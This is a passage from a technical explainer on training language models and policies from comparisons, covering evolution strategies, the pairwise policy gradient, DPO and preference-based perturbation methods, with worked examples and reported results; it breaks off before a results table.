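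Both limits get worse as d grows, so a method can avoid the cost of many parameters only if the function has some special structure. Cai, McKenzie and colleagues (2020), in *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator*, consider gradients that are concentrated in roughly s of their d entries. They treat each comparison as a one-bit measurement yᵢ of the slope in a random direction zᵢ, with +1 for uphill and −1 for downhill. Their algorithm then finds the vector v that makes

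Σ yᵢ(zᵢ·v)

as large as possible, subject to limits on the length of v and on how widely it spreads over the parameters. Without the limit on spread, the best v would just be the plain average of the uphill directions, rescaled to the maximum length.

With that limit, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to s log(2d/s). For s = 10 and a million parameters, this expression is about 122, and doubling the number of parameters adds only about 7. The actual number is larger by a factor that depends on the required accuracy and the oracle's reliability. The proof assumes κ = 1, which is unrealistic for near ties, whether the chooser is a person or a noisy computer measurement. Because one-bit measurements don't give the gradient's length, Cai and colleagues either fix the step in advance or use further comparisons to test longer steps.

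### Evolution strategies on language models

Evolution strategies (ES) perturb a whole population of copies instead of two. In one iteration, the computer makes N copies of the model at θ + σεᵢ, where every entry of εᵢ is an independent random number from a standard normal distribution. It measures a reward Rᵢ for each copy and then updates the parameters:

θ ← θ + (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ, where Zᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

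The step size α controls how far θ moves towards copies with above-average rewards and away from the others. Three copies with rewards of 0.26, 0.30 and 0.34 have Z values of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Rewards of 0.06, 0.10 and 0.14 would give the same values, so only relative performance matters.

With N = 2, the better copy always has a Z of +1 and the worse copy −1, however large the gap in reward, so the smallest evolution strategy uses only which copy did better. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) identifies this loss of scale as a cause of failure in small populations. Another problem it describes is that few pairs carry a usable signal when each answer is either right or wrong. A small perturbation may change none of the answers, so both copies get the same reward.

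Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used ES to train language models with up to 8 billion parameters, adjusting all of them. They used a population of 30, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million parameters. The perturbed models always chose the most probable next token, so any difference in reward came from the parameters. The team stored only the random seed of each perturbation and regenerated the noise when needed. Not computing gradients also saved a good deal of memory.

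Qiu and colleagues' main test was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared ES with PPO and with GRPO, a policy gradient method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. They tried two group sizes for GRPO, and the table gives the better result.

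| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Across all seven models, ES raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 18 for PPO and 21 for GRPO. In most cases, it matched the other methods with less than 20% as many evaluations of training problems. The researchers tuned PPO and GRPO for each model but used one set of ES settings throughout, so tuning didn't bias the comparison towards ES. However, Countdown is a narrow task, and the models are small by present standards.

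In another test, they rewarded a model only for short answers. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless a KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point. ES never did this, even without a penalty. ES reached a reward of about 0.92 with a KL divergence of 0.81 from the original model, while GRPO reached about 0.91 with a divergence of 1.59. Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES avoids meaningless outputs because it favours parameter settings for which nearby settings also score well, and the settings near one that earns its reward through such outputs usually score worse.

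ES can also use rewards that depend on how a model behaves in several separate conversations. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked each perturbed model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. They rewarded the model for answering correctly and for accurately saying whether it knew the answer. A 3-billion-parameter model rose from 0.29 to 1.02 on a measure of how well those claims separate right answers from wrong ones, where 0 is chance and about 1 is moderate.

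### Why 30 copies can be enough

By the earlier calculation, finding a direction within 45 degrees of the gradient would take 11 billion choices for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Hyper-ES* (2026) similarly argues that applying ES directly to language models should be ineffective and unstable, because almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the useful one. It proposes searching a much smaller space built from directions already known to reduce the loss.

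An update can still work when it is almost entirely perpendicular to the gradient, as long as moving in those perpendicular directions doesn't raise the loss. Suppose the loss depends on only ten combinations of a billion parameters. The update then needs to be accurate only within those ten dimensions. About 16 choices are enough to bring that part of the update within 45 degrees of the gradient, and nobody has to know in advance which ten combinations matter.

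Qiu and colleagues suggested that this kind of low effective dimension might explain their result. The idea comes from *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020). In that paper, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta found that adjusting a small number of random combinations of a language model's parameters can train it on a new task nearly as well as adjusting every parameter. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites a more extreme case, in which a model learned mathematical reasoning by changing only 13 parameters.

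Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* that the reward curves noticeably in only a few directions, so a random perturbation has a fair chance of containing some improvement. Cognizant, where some of the researchers work, says in its summary, *Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), that larger models have a lower effective dimension, which would make them easier to train this way.

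The explanation applies to models that have already learned a lot. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that training a language model from scratch needs large populations and that methods using only two points are unsuitable.

Low dimension doesn't fully explain what happens during training, though. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found that all 30 perturbed copies can be worse than the model they came from for much of a training run, while that model keeps improving. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 500 iterations on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, using the same 800 problems each time. At first, a substantial share of the copies beat the current model, but partway through training that fell to zero. They saw the same pattern in another language model and in a 60,000-parameter network trained to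 recognise handwritten digits.

A bowl-shaped loss shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 100 parameters, the loss is half the squared distance from the minimum, and the starting distance is 1. With σ = 0.3, moving to the better of two opposite copies lowers the loss by about 0.024 on average because that copy is on the downhill side, but curvature raises it by 0.045, so the loss typically ends up higher than it started. The comparison still shows which side is downhill, so a method can improve by using the winner only as a direction. A shorter step of 0.05 in that direction lowers the loss by about 0.003 on average.

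*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) tested this difference on an artificial problem with 128 parameters. When 32 or more parameters affected the score, a genetic algorithm that kept only its best children never found the target region, and even the best child was worse than its parent. When all 128 parameters affected the score, ES succeeded in all 24 runs, or in 18 of 24 when the landscape was rougher.

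In a space with billions of dimensions, random perturbations all have almost the same length. If curvature lowers every copy's reward by about the same amount, ES removes that shared drop when it subtracts the mean reward, and the remaining differences indicate the slope. To check this, Dailey and colleagues tested 300 directions at several perturbation sizes. Directions that did relatively well at large sizes, where every copy was worse than the current model, also tended to do well at small sizes.

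They then tried following only the best of the 30 directions, with a step as long as a normal ES update. The model improved, but more slowly than with the weighted average. With smaller perturbations, more copies beat the current model, but training made much less progress. Tiny changes in the parameters make the measured accuracy jump, and when the perturbation size σ is small, these jumps act like measurement error and hide the slope.

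Dailey and colleagues express the trade-off in a formula for the average gain in reward from one update:

gain ≈ α‖g‖² / √(‖g‖² + ½σ² tr(Q²) + s²/σ²) − (α²/2N) tr(Q).

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, s is the standard deviation of the measurement error, and Q is the matrix of curvatures. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Increasing σ reduces the measurement error term, s²/σ², but increases the curvature term beside it. The best compromise is σ = (2s²/tr(Q²))^(1/4). The final term accounts for sideways movement, and a larger population reduces it. Once this term is small, adding more copies brings almost no further gain. In the Sudoku experiment, that happened at about 30 copies.

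The formula also sets a lower limit on the effective dimension. Let r = (tr Q)²/tr(Q²), which equals the number of curved directions if all of them curve equally. In this model, the average copy can be at most √(r/2) standard deviations worse than the model it came from, so a gap of three standard deviations would require r to be at least 18. A reward that depended on only two or three directions therefore wouldn't produce the paradox, though the effective dimension may still be tiny compared with 7 billion.

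### Replication and forgetting

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) tested ES independently of the group that introduced the 30-copy method. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 examples of each of four tasks. ES ran for 300 iterations, with 30 copies per iteration.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 78.6% |
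| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 76.5% |
| Reading comprehension | 83.7% | 86.6% | 88.1% |

ES did better on every task, but its lead on Countdown was 4 percentage points, much less than Qiu and colleagues found with most of their models. The replication is stronger evidence that ES can compete with policy gradients than that it is far superior.

ES and GRPO reached similar accuracy but changed the parameters very differently. After 100 iterations on Countdown, ES had moved the parameters 87 times as far as GRPO had, in an almost perpendicular direction. Most of the ES movement was a random walk. If the reward were flat, T iterations would move the parameters about α√(Td/N). With α = 0.00075, T = 100, d = 4 billion and N = 30, that is 86.6, and Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3. After 400 iterations across all four tasks, the formula gives 173.2, and they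 measured 173.0.

This drift did little harm to accuracy on the tasks being trained. When the researchers mixed the parameters of the ES and GRPO models in various proportions, accuracy on those tasks didn't collapse at any mixture. But a parameter change that barely affects one task can affect another. After training on the four tasks in turn, the ES model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO's had risen slightly. ES did better on a test of following instructions, gaining 2.2 points while GRPO lost 1.3. In a single run with a smaller Llama model, Countdown accuracy fell from 37% to 20% as ES trained on the other three tasks, but rose slightly with GRPO.

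*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also finds that ES is competitive with GRPO on the trained task but that the model steadily loses earlier abilities, though the paper measured forgetting on only one other task. It reports about 1,000 times as much drift with ES as with GRPO. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports 41 to 44 times as much in four models, and suggests that much of the drift may be in directions that hardly affect the reward.

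Distance alone is therefore a poor measure of damage. Hoy and colleagues found that moving a model a given distance along GRPO's update harmed its general abilities more than moving it the same distance along the ES update. ES did more damage to general knowledge overall because it moved the model much farther. Stopping after 100 iterations per task instead of 300 avoided the sharpest losses on earlier tasks but somewhat reduced accuracy on each new one. By the random-walk formula, increasing the population to 120 would halve the drift, but each iteration would require four times as many evaluations.

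## What do the two procedures have in common mathematically?

Both procedures can use the same formula to improve a model. It takes two random options, subtracts the second option's reward from the first's, and multiplies the difference by the parameter change that makes the first option more likely and the second less likely. The options are outputs when training from human comparisons and parameter settings when choosing by loss.

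### One formula for both

Suppose a policy π with parameters θ gives an output y, which has reward r(y). The gradient ∇log π(y) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of y fastest. The policy gradient, which is the slope of the average reward, is the average over the policy's outputs of

r(y) ∇log π(y).

On its own, ∇log π(y) averages to zero, because the probabilities of all outputs must add up to 1. Subtracting a number from r(y) therefore leaves the average unchanged, as long as the number doesn't depend on y. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) calls such a number a baseline and notes that it can come from the policy's other, independent outputs. With two independent outputs, y₁ and y₂, each reward can be the baseline for the other. Averaging the two estimates gives

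½ (r₁ − r₂)(∇log π(y₁) − ∇log π(y₂)).

*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) derives a version of this formula and calls it the pairwise policy gradient. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that it equals the ordinary policy gradient on average.

For example, suppose a policy has one parameter, θ, and two possible outputs, A with a reward of 3 and B with a reward of 1. The probability of A is the logistic function of θ, currently 60%, so ∇log π is 0.4 for A and −0.6 for B. If the two samples differ, the formula gives ½ × 2 × 1 = 1 in either order. If they are the same, it gives 0. They differ 48% of the time, so the average is 0.48, which equals the true slope of the average reward.

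Nothing in the derivation requires the output to be a text or a movement. It can be a whole parameter vector, θ + σε, where every entry of ε is an independent standard normal number. The policy is then a normal distribution centred on θ, and ∇log π is ε/σ, because moving the centre towards a sample makes that sample more likely. Substituting this into the formula gives

(R₁ − R₂)(ε₁ − ε₂) / (2σ),

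where R₁ and R₂ are the rewards of the two perturbed copies. This is the evolution-strategies estimate for a population of two. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, use a version for any population size, which reduces to this one when there are two copies.

The toy model from the beginning had parameters (2.0, 5.0). Its two copies were (2.1, 4.8), with a loss of 0.84, and (1.9, 5.1), with a loss of 0.91. If σ = 0.1, the perturbations ε are (1, −2) and (−1, 1). If the reward is the negative loss, the formula gives 0.07 × (2, −3) / 0.2 = (0.7, −1.05), so the update raises the first parameter and lowers the second.

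The general connection appeared earlier in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017), which derives evolution strategies from the same identity as the policy gradient. The paper describes policy gradient methods as adding noise to actions and evolution strategies as adding noise to parameters. In both cases, the noise gives the average reward a slope even if the reward itself jumps, as when an answer is either right or wrong. With noisy parameters, this is the slope of the average reward across the perturbed copies, which can differ slightly from the slope of the reward at θ itself.

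Mirrored perturbations, ε and −ε, need an extra factor of one half. Putting them into the formula gives (R₊ − R₋)ε/σ, whereas the correct estimate is

(R₊ − R₋)ε / (2σ).

The formula assumes the two options are independent, so that each reward is a valid baseline for the other. Mirrored copies aren't independent. If moving along ε raises the reward, moving along −ε usually lowers it, so subtracting the second reward counts the same slope twice.

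The pair formula extends to larger groups. If a method weights each option by its reward minus the average reward of the others, the result is exactly the average of the pair formula over all possible pairs, of which a population of 30 has 435. The same applies to policy gradient methods that compare each answer with the rest of its group, apart from any further rescaling of the rewards.

Kaya and Hashemi used this fact to replace mirrored pairs with independent copies. When the reward is linear in the parameters, one independent pair is exactly as accurate as one mirrored pair, but in a larger population each independent copy forms a pair with every other copy. In tests on parts of a language model, this roughly halved the squared error of the estimate for the same number of evaluations.

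However, better estimates did not reliably produce better models. With equal numbers of evaluations, 13 of 14 comparisons of the trained models showed no clear difference. The gains came from using fewer evaluations per update and making more updates in the same time. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 80.0% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 65.9% when trained with mirrored pairs.

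### When only the winner is known

A comparison gives the sign of r₁ − r₂ but not its size. Let c be +1 if the first option wins and −1 if the second does. The formula becomes

½ c (∇log π(y₁) − ∇log π(y₂)).

For the toy model, this is (10, −15), which points in the same direction as (0.7, −1.05) but is longer. Over many pairs, the average direction can also change, because a near tie now counts as much as a large gap.

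Keeping the better of two perturbed copies also follows this formula, with random movement added. The midpoint between the two toy copies is (2.0, 4.95), and the winner is offset from it by (0.1, −0.15). This offset is exactly σ² times the comparison formula. The midpoint is random but on average equals the current θ, so over many steps only the offset, which depends on the comparison, has a preferred direction.

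Christiano's gradient method in *Optimizing with comparisons*, which holds the second output's distribution fixed, also leads to the formula above. When the verdict c is +1 or −1, the gradient of the expected comparison is the average of c ∇log π(y₁). Swapping the outputs reverses the sign of c, and averaging the two versions gives that formula.

The update maximises the average of c. If there are no ties, this average is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, or twice the chance of winning minus 1. Each step therefore raises the policy's chance of beating its current self, but not necessarily its average reward. In the example with outputs A and B, the current policy gives A 60% of the time. A new policy that gave A 80% of the time would win 32% of comparisons with the current one, lose 12% and tie the rest. For perturbed parameters, the update raises the chance that a noisy copy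 of the new θ beats a noisy copy of the old one.

After each step, the improved policy becomes the opponent, so the objective changes. If the options have a consistent order, the best one still beats all the others. If they don't, as in rock-paper-scissors, Christiano treats the comparison as a game between two copies of the policy. He observes that if training converges, it reaches the game's equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Training might instead cycle, with a policy that favours rock giving way to one that favours paper, then scissors.

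DPO's gradient contains the same difference between two log-probability gradients, multiplied by a weight that starts at one half. So if the pairs come from the current model, the first DPO step is β times the comparison formula. The weight then changes with the model's probabilities, not with the size of the reward gap.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which this goes wrong. In one pair, the rewards differ by 10 and the model assigns both options about equal probability, so the weight is 0.50. In another, the rewards differ by only 0.01, but the model assigns much more probability to the worse option, so the weight is 0.92. Training then corrects the trivial mistake more strongly. Their remedy is to give more weight to pairs with larger reward gaps. In tests on problems such as choosing which places to visit within a travel budget, this consistently improved on unweighted comparisons,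 although a program can measure the gap exactly in such problems, which a human rater can't do.

### Changes to the rewards that make no difference

A constant added to both rewards cancels in r₁ − r₂. Suppose A and B are worth 103 and 101 instead of 3 and 1. Without a baseline, a single sample of A gives an estimate of 103 × 0.4 = 41.2, and a single sample of B gives 101 × −0.6 = −60.6. The expected estimate is still 0.48, but it would take a very large number of samples to measure it accurately. The pair formula still gives 1 or 0.

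This matters for reward models because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine the constant, which can differ from one prompt to the next. Wu and colleagues point out that PPO is sensitive to such constants, so two reward models that predict the same preferences can produce different policies. PPO trains another network to predict the typical reward for a prompt and subtracts its prediction, but that network is unnecessary when there is a pair of answers to compare.

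A noiseless choice also stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the options. Rewards of 1, 2 and 10 produce the same winners as rewards of 1, 9 and 10. In the full formula, such a rescaling can change the choice probabilities, because they depend on the difference r₁ − r₂.

However, the rescaling has to apply to the whole value being compared. If one clip has rewards of 3 and 3 and another has 5 and 0, the first wins by 6 to 5. Squaring each total preserves the result, but squaring each reward before adding makes the second clip win by 25 to 18. The same can happen with losses. A copy with losses of 1 and 1 on two examples has a lower average than a copy with losses of 0.1 and 2.5, but taking the logarithm of each loss before averaging reverses the order.

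Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove limits on what noiseless comparisons can reveal about the rewards of individual steps. Even with unlimited data on every possible stretch of behaviour, these comparisons never determine the overall scale of the rewards. In some tasks, they reveal only the order of the rewards and which of them are zero. This can be too little to find the best policy when actions have uncertain results, as in Knox and colleagues' gamble example.

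Evolution strategies can make deliberate use of this invariance. Salimans and colleagues replaced each copy's reward with a value based on its rank, so that one extreme reward couldn't dominate an update. The computer has the rewards as numbers, but the ranking keeps only their order. If the rank values are evenly spaced, the result is the comparison formula averaged over all pairs. In a population of five, for example, the best copy beats four others and the next beats three and loses to one, so the wins minus losses, from best to worst, are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Dividing these by four gives the fitness in Christiano's evolutionary sketch, if each copy's opponents are the other four.

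### Learning from two poor options

The formula uses only the difference between the two options, so neither has to be good. The two toy copies, with losses of 0.84 and 0.91, would produce the same update whether the current model's loss was 0.80 or 0.90. This is how a model can improve even when all its perturbed copies are worse than it, as Dailey and colleagues found.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested a similar idea with language-model answers, treating more bold section headings as better. They started with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that averaged 5.9 such headings per answer, and trained it either to imitate answers with few headings or, using DPO, to prefer one answer to another.

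| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Both answers in the successful pair had fewer headings than the model already wrote, but the preferred answer had more than the rejected one. The two controls suggest that this difference, rather than DPO training in general, caused the model to write more headings. Such training can also go too far. The model turned nearly every word into a heading because the comparisons indicated a direction but not where to stop.

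The same approach worked for general quality, with smaller effects. Geng and colleagues took a public preference dataset and removed the answers written by models about as good as the 3-billion-parameter Llama or better. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama to imitate the remaining preferred answers lowered its average score on eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1. Training it instead to prefer those answers to the rejected ones raised the score to 64.5.

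In a larger experiment, the preferred answers all came from a 3-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a model half that size. No person or AI judge compared the answers. The researchers assumed that the larger model's were better. On a set of 11 tests, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3, an open model with the same starting point whose preference data came from much stronger models.

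Geng and colleagues found that the preferred answer shouldn't be much worse than what the model already produces. Above that threshold, the size of the difference between the two answers mattered most.

The pair formula doesn't guarantee these results, because it assumes that both options come from the current policy, and here other models wrote most of the answers. Geng and colleagues instead prove for logistic regression, a much simpler model, that the difference between two weak teachers can improve a stronger student with high probability, even if either teacher alone would mislead it.

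### Removing what the two options share

A prompt's difficulty cancels when two answers to it are compared, just as a rater's mood does. Suppose difficulty shifts rewards with a standard deviation of 3 points, and one answer is 1 point better than another after adjusting for difficulty. If the answers are to different prompts, the better one gets the higher reward only 59% of the time. If they are to the same prompt, the better one always gets the higher reward.

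The corresponding step for perturbed models is to test both copies on the same data, as Kaya and Hashemi do with mirrored pairs. The 2017 comparisons lacked this advantage because the two clips usually began in different situations.

### What noisy choices add

As with Thurstone's handwriting specimens, the frequency of a noisy rater's choices shows how large a gap is, provided that the link function is known. Under Bradley-Terry, an option that wins with probability P is better by

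gap = ln(P / (1 − P)).

Measuring the win rate accurately can take many answers. With n independent answers, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 0.5/√n. Distinguishing 52.5% from 50% by two standard errors requires a standard error of 1.25 percentage points, which takes about 1,600 answers.

| Gap | Win rate | Answers needed to distinguish the win rate from 50% | Answers needed to measure the gap with a standard error of 0.1 |
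|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1,600 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 19 | 510 |
| 5 | 99.3% | a handful | 15,000 |

Small gaps are hard to detect, while large gaps are easy to detect but hard to measure, because the estimate depends almost entirely on the rare comparisons that the worse option wins. At a gap of 5, it wins only about once in 150 comparisons.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in theory, noisy comparisons can reveal more about rewards than perfect ones. With unlimited data, Bradley-Terry choices determine the reward of every step exactly. This assumes that raters can compare any two stretches of behaviour, including ones of different lengths, so a constant added to every reward does not cancel out. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the form of the noise.

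Noise in the verdicts also brings the comparison formula closer to the policy gradient, without requiring an estimate of the gap. Under Bradley-Terry, the average verdict on a pair is 2P − 1, which is 0.05 for a gap of 0.1, 0.46 for a gap of 1 and 0.99 for a gap of 5. The average verdict is about half the gap when the gap is small, so the average update is about half the policy gradient. As the gap grows, the average verdict levels off near 1, the value it would have if the rater made no mistakes.

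If the link function is unknown, the win rates still give the order of the options, as long as a better option is always more likely to win, but the sizes of the gaps between them become uncertain. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) lists several alternatives to the logistic curve, including Thurstone's normal curve and the Cauchy curve, which allows for occasional very large errors of judgement. The table shows the gap that each curve implies for the same win rate, in units where a 73% win rate corresponds to a gap of 1.

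| Win rate | Logistic | Normal | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 88% | 2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 99.3% | 5 | 4.0 | 54 |

The logistic and normal curves imply similar gaps until the win rate is very high, but the Cauchy curve implies a far larger gap at a win rate of 99.3%. A small change to the logistic curve can also matter. A win rate of 94% implies a gap of 2.75 under the plain logistic formula, but 4.5 if raters answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017.

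The choice of curve matters least when two options are almost equally good. All three curves are almost straight near 50%, so under any of them a win rate of 52% implies about twice the gap that 51% does. The choice therefore matters little when comparing slightly perturbed copies of a model, because only the relative sizes of the gaps affect the direction of the update. But small gaps also take the most answers to detect.

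## What happens when preferences choose between perturbed models?

Several methods apply the analogy directly by using preferences to choose which way to move a model's parameters. So far, people have made few of these choices. The largest test with raters used a simulated panel, and the method that has improved language models uses preferences from a stored dataset.

The idea predates the 2017 experiments. Zhang and Ying trace it to Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag in 2011 and to Busa-Fekete and colleagues in 2014, who used preferences between trajectories (an agent's complete runs) to guide an evolutionary search for better policies. Busa-Fekete and colleagues used a racing algorithm, which stops comparing a candidate once its place among the others is clear. For years, researchers had not proved that learning policies directly from preferences would work, or how many preferences it would take,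 though recent papers have tried to.

### Ranking several copies at once

Ranking six options gives more information than comparing two, and people can usually manage it. Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, developed a method that uses nothing but rankings. In each round, the computer makes m perturbed copies of the current parameters, θ + μξᵢ, where μ is a small distance and ξᵢ is a vector of standard normal noise. A rater puts the best k copies in order. The computer then splits the ranking into pairs and updates the parameters:

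θ ← θ + η × average of (winner's noise − loser's noise),

where η is the step size. A full ranking of six copies contains 15 pairs. From best to worst, the six noise vectors have weights of 5/15, 3/15, 1/15, −1/15, −3/15 and −5/15 in the average. These are the wins minus losses of a rank-based evolution strategy, except that the ranks can come from a person.

Which comparisons are made matters as well as how many. On two test functions with 100 variables, fully ranking 10 perturbed copies worked better than picking the best of 100, even though the ranking gives only 45 comparisons and the single choice gives 99. All 99 involve the same winner, so the random sideways part of its noise never averages out.

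Tang and colleagues prove that the smallest gradient the method reaches in T rounds is at most proportional to √(d/T), where d is the number of parameters. Doubling d therefore requires at most twice as many rounds for the same guarantee. The proof assumes a smooth function and a rater who never makes a mistake.

In most of their tests, a program ranked the runs by their true rewards. They trained simple policies with 18 to 108 parameters for three simulated robots. Rankings of five runs worked about as well as the five exact rewards. Such a ranking contains ten pairwise comparisons, but these overlap, so they give less information than ten separate ones. In a test against Cai and colleagues' one-bit method, ranking five runs did better than the one-bit method with four independent comparisons but worse than it did with ten.

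People did the ranking in one experiment, which used Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a text prompt and a block of random noise into a picture. The researchers perturbed the noise, a list of 576 numbers, and kept the model's parameters fixed, so the options were different starting points for the same model. Because the sampler added no further randomness, a small change in the noise usually gave a similar picture.

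Each session started from the best of several random pictures, and each round showed six pictures. In one round, the person ranked as many of the best pictures as they wanted, and the ranking gave a direction. In the next, they picked a favourite from a set that included the current picture, the best one from the ranking, and pictures at several distances along that direction. A session took 10 to 20 rounds, or 60 to 120 pictures.

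The researchers did the ranking themselves. In the examples they published, the final pictures have more accurate fingers and eyes, or include the orange juice that the prompt asked for. They also tried ranking with CLIP instead, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. After 50 rounds with CLIP, some pictures looked worse than the initial ones.

This is weak evidence for the ranking method, because its designers also judged the results and the procedure always keeps the best picture so far. Someone who looked through 100 random variations and kept a favourite would probably also have ended up with a better picture. If half of 20 rounds were full rankings, the session would contain about 200 overlapping comparisons, but by the earlier calculation, getting within 45 degrees of the gradient takes about 900 independent comparisons when there are 576 numbers to adjust.

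Using human raters also limits how small the perturbation size μ can be, because people can't rank pictures that look identical. Tang and colleagues advise using the smallest μ at which people can still see a difference.

### Asking a panel about pairs of runs

A person watching an agent doesn't see how good its policy is on average. They see one run, and a worse policy can have a lucky one. Zhang and Ying therefore ask many people about many pairs of runs. One update works as follows:

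1. Draw a random direction v of length 1, and perturb the current parameters θ to θ + μv.
2. Run the current policy and the perturbed policy N times each, and pair up the runs.
3. Show each pair to M people, and record the share p who prefer the perturbed policy's run.
4. Convert each share into a gap in reward by inverting the link function. Under Bradley-Terry, the gap is ln(p/(1 − p)).
5. Average the N gaps to estimate how much better the perturbed policy is.
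6. Move θ by α × (d/μ) × (average gap) × v, where α is the learning rate.

Suppose 60%, 45% and 55% of the panel prefer the perturbed policy's run in three pairs. The gaps are 0.41, −0.20 and 0.20, and average about 0.14. With 100 parameters, μ = 0.5 and α = 0.01, θ moves 0.27 in the direction v. If the average gap had been negative, θ would have moved the opposite way.

Counting votes would be simpler, but it can favour the wrong policy. Suppose the perturbed policy's run is better by 2 points in 60% of pairs and worse by 4 points in the rest. Its average reward is 0.4 points lower, yet under Bradley-Terry it wins about 54% of all votes. Converting each pair's vote share into a reward gap before averaging recovers the −0.4.

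Each pair needs a panel because of that conversion. A share of 0% or 100% would imply an infinite gap, so Zhang and Ying trim the shares, keeping them between 0.1% and 99.9% in their experiments. With only one person per pair, every share is at one of these limits, and every estimated gap is 6.9 or −6.9. If the true gap is always 1, the estimates average 3.2, and adding more pairs doesn't correct the error.

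The same problem rules out very small perturbations, because the update multiplies any error in the average gap by d/μ. The proof therefore uses a larger μ than methods that can measure the reward directly.

### How the number of answers grows

Zhang and Ying's main theorem concerns the squared length of the gradient at a randomly chosen point in training. After T updates, its expected value is at most a constant times

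Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd√d/√N,

where H is the number of timesteps in a run. The first term comes from the search, which tries only one random direction per update. The second is the error from estimating each preference share with M people, and the third is the error from judging a policy by N runs. A small gradient means that training has nearly levelled off, possibly at a policy that is only the best in its neighbourhood.

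If the number of parameters grows, T, M and N must all grow to keep the three terms the same size. The table omits the logarithm.

| | Grows with | If d doubles | If d is 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates, T | d | × 2 | × 10 |
| People per pair, M | d⁴ | × 16 | × 10,000 |
| Pairs per update, N | d³ | × 8 | × 1,000 |
| Total answers, T × M × N | d⁸ | × 256 | × 100 million |

The total needed to bring the squared gradient down to ε is proportional to d⁸H³/ε⁵, up to a logarithmic factor. For a model with a billion parameters, d⁸ is 10⁷².

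This is an upper limit on the number of answers needed, not a measurement. The theorem shows that this many answers are enough, but not that fewer would fail. It also doesn't account for special structure, such as a reward that depends on only a few combinations of the parameters.

A rough calculation gives a smaller number. Suppose each answer compares the current policy with a new perturbed copy, and the typical gap between them is Δ. When Δ is small, the average verdict is about Δ/2, and finding a direction within 45 degrees of the gradient takes about 4d/Δ² answers, where d is the number of parameters. With 100 parameters and a typical gap of 0.1, that is 40,000 answers, or about 44 hours at 4 seconds each. If the reward depends on only ten combinations of the parameters, d becomes 10 and the number falls to 4,000. Chance variation in individual runs would raise both figures.

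Even 4,000 answers is a lot for one update, since the 2017 experiments used only 5,500 for a whole Atari run. Zhang and Ying's method also uses each answer only once. They acknowledge that needing so many fresh answers may make their algorithm impractical. They suggest replacing people with AI judges, or carrying over part of each earlier update so that its answers keep some influence.

### The simulated panel

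Zhang and Ying tested the method on a grid of 25 squares, about half of which had a positive or negative reward. An agent started in the centre and moved 20 times, and each move had a 40% chance of going in the opposite direction. The policy had 100 parameters, one for each of the four possible moves on each square. A program simulated a panel of 1,000 people.

The experiments compared two versions of the algorithm, one that perturbs all the parameters and one that perturbs 20 at a time. The table shows the final policy's average total reward. The Weibull raters follow an asymmetric link function, so it matters which run comes first.

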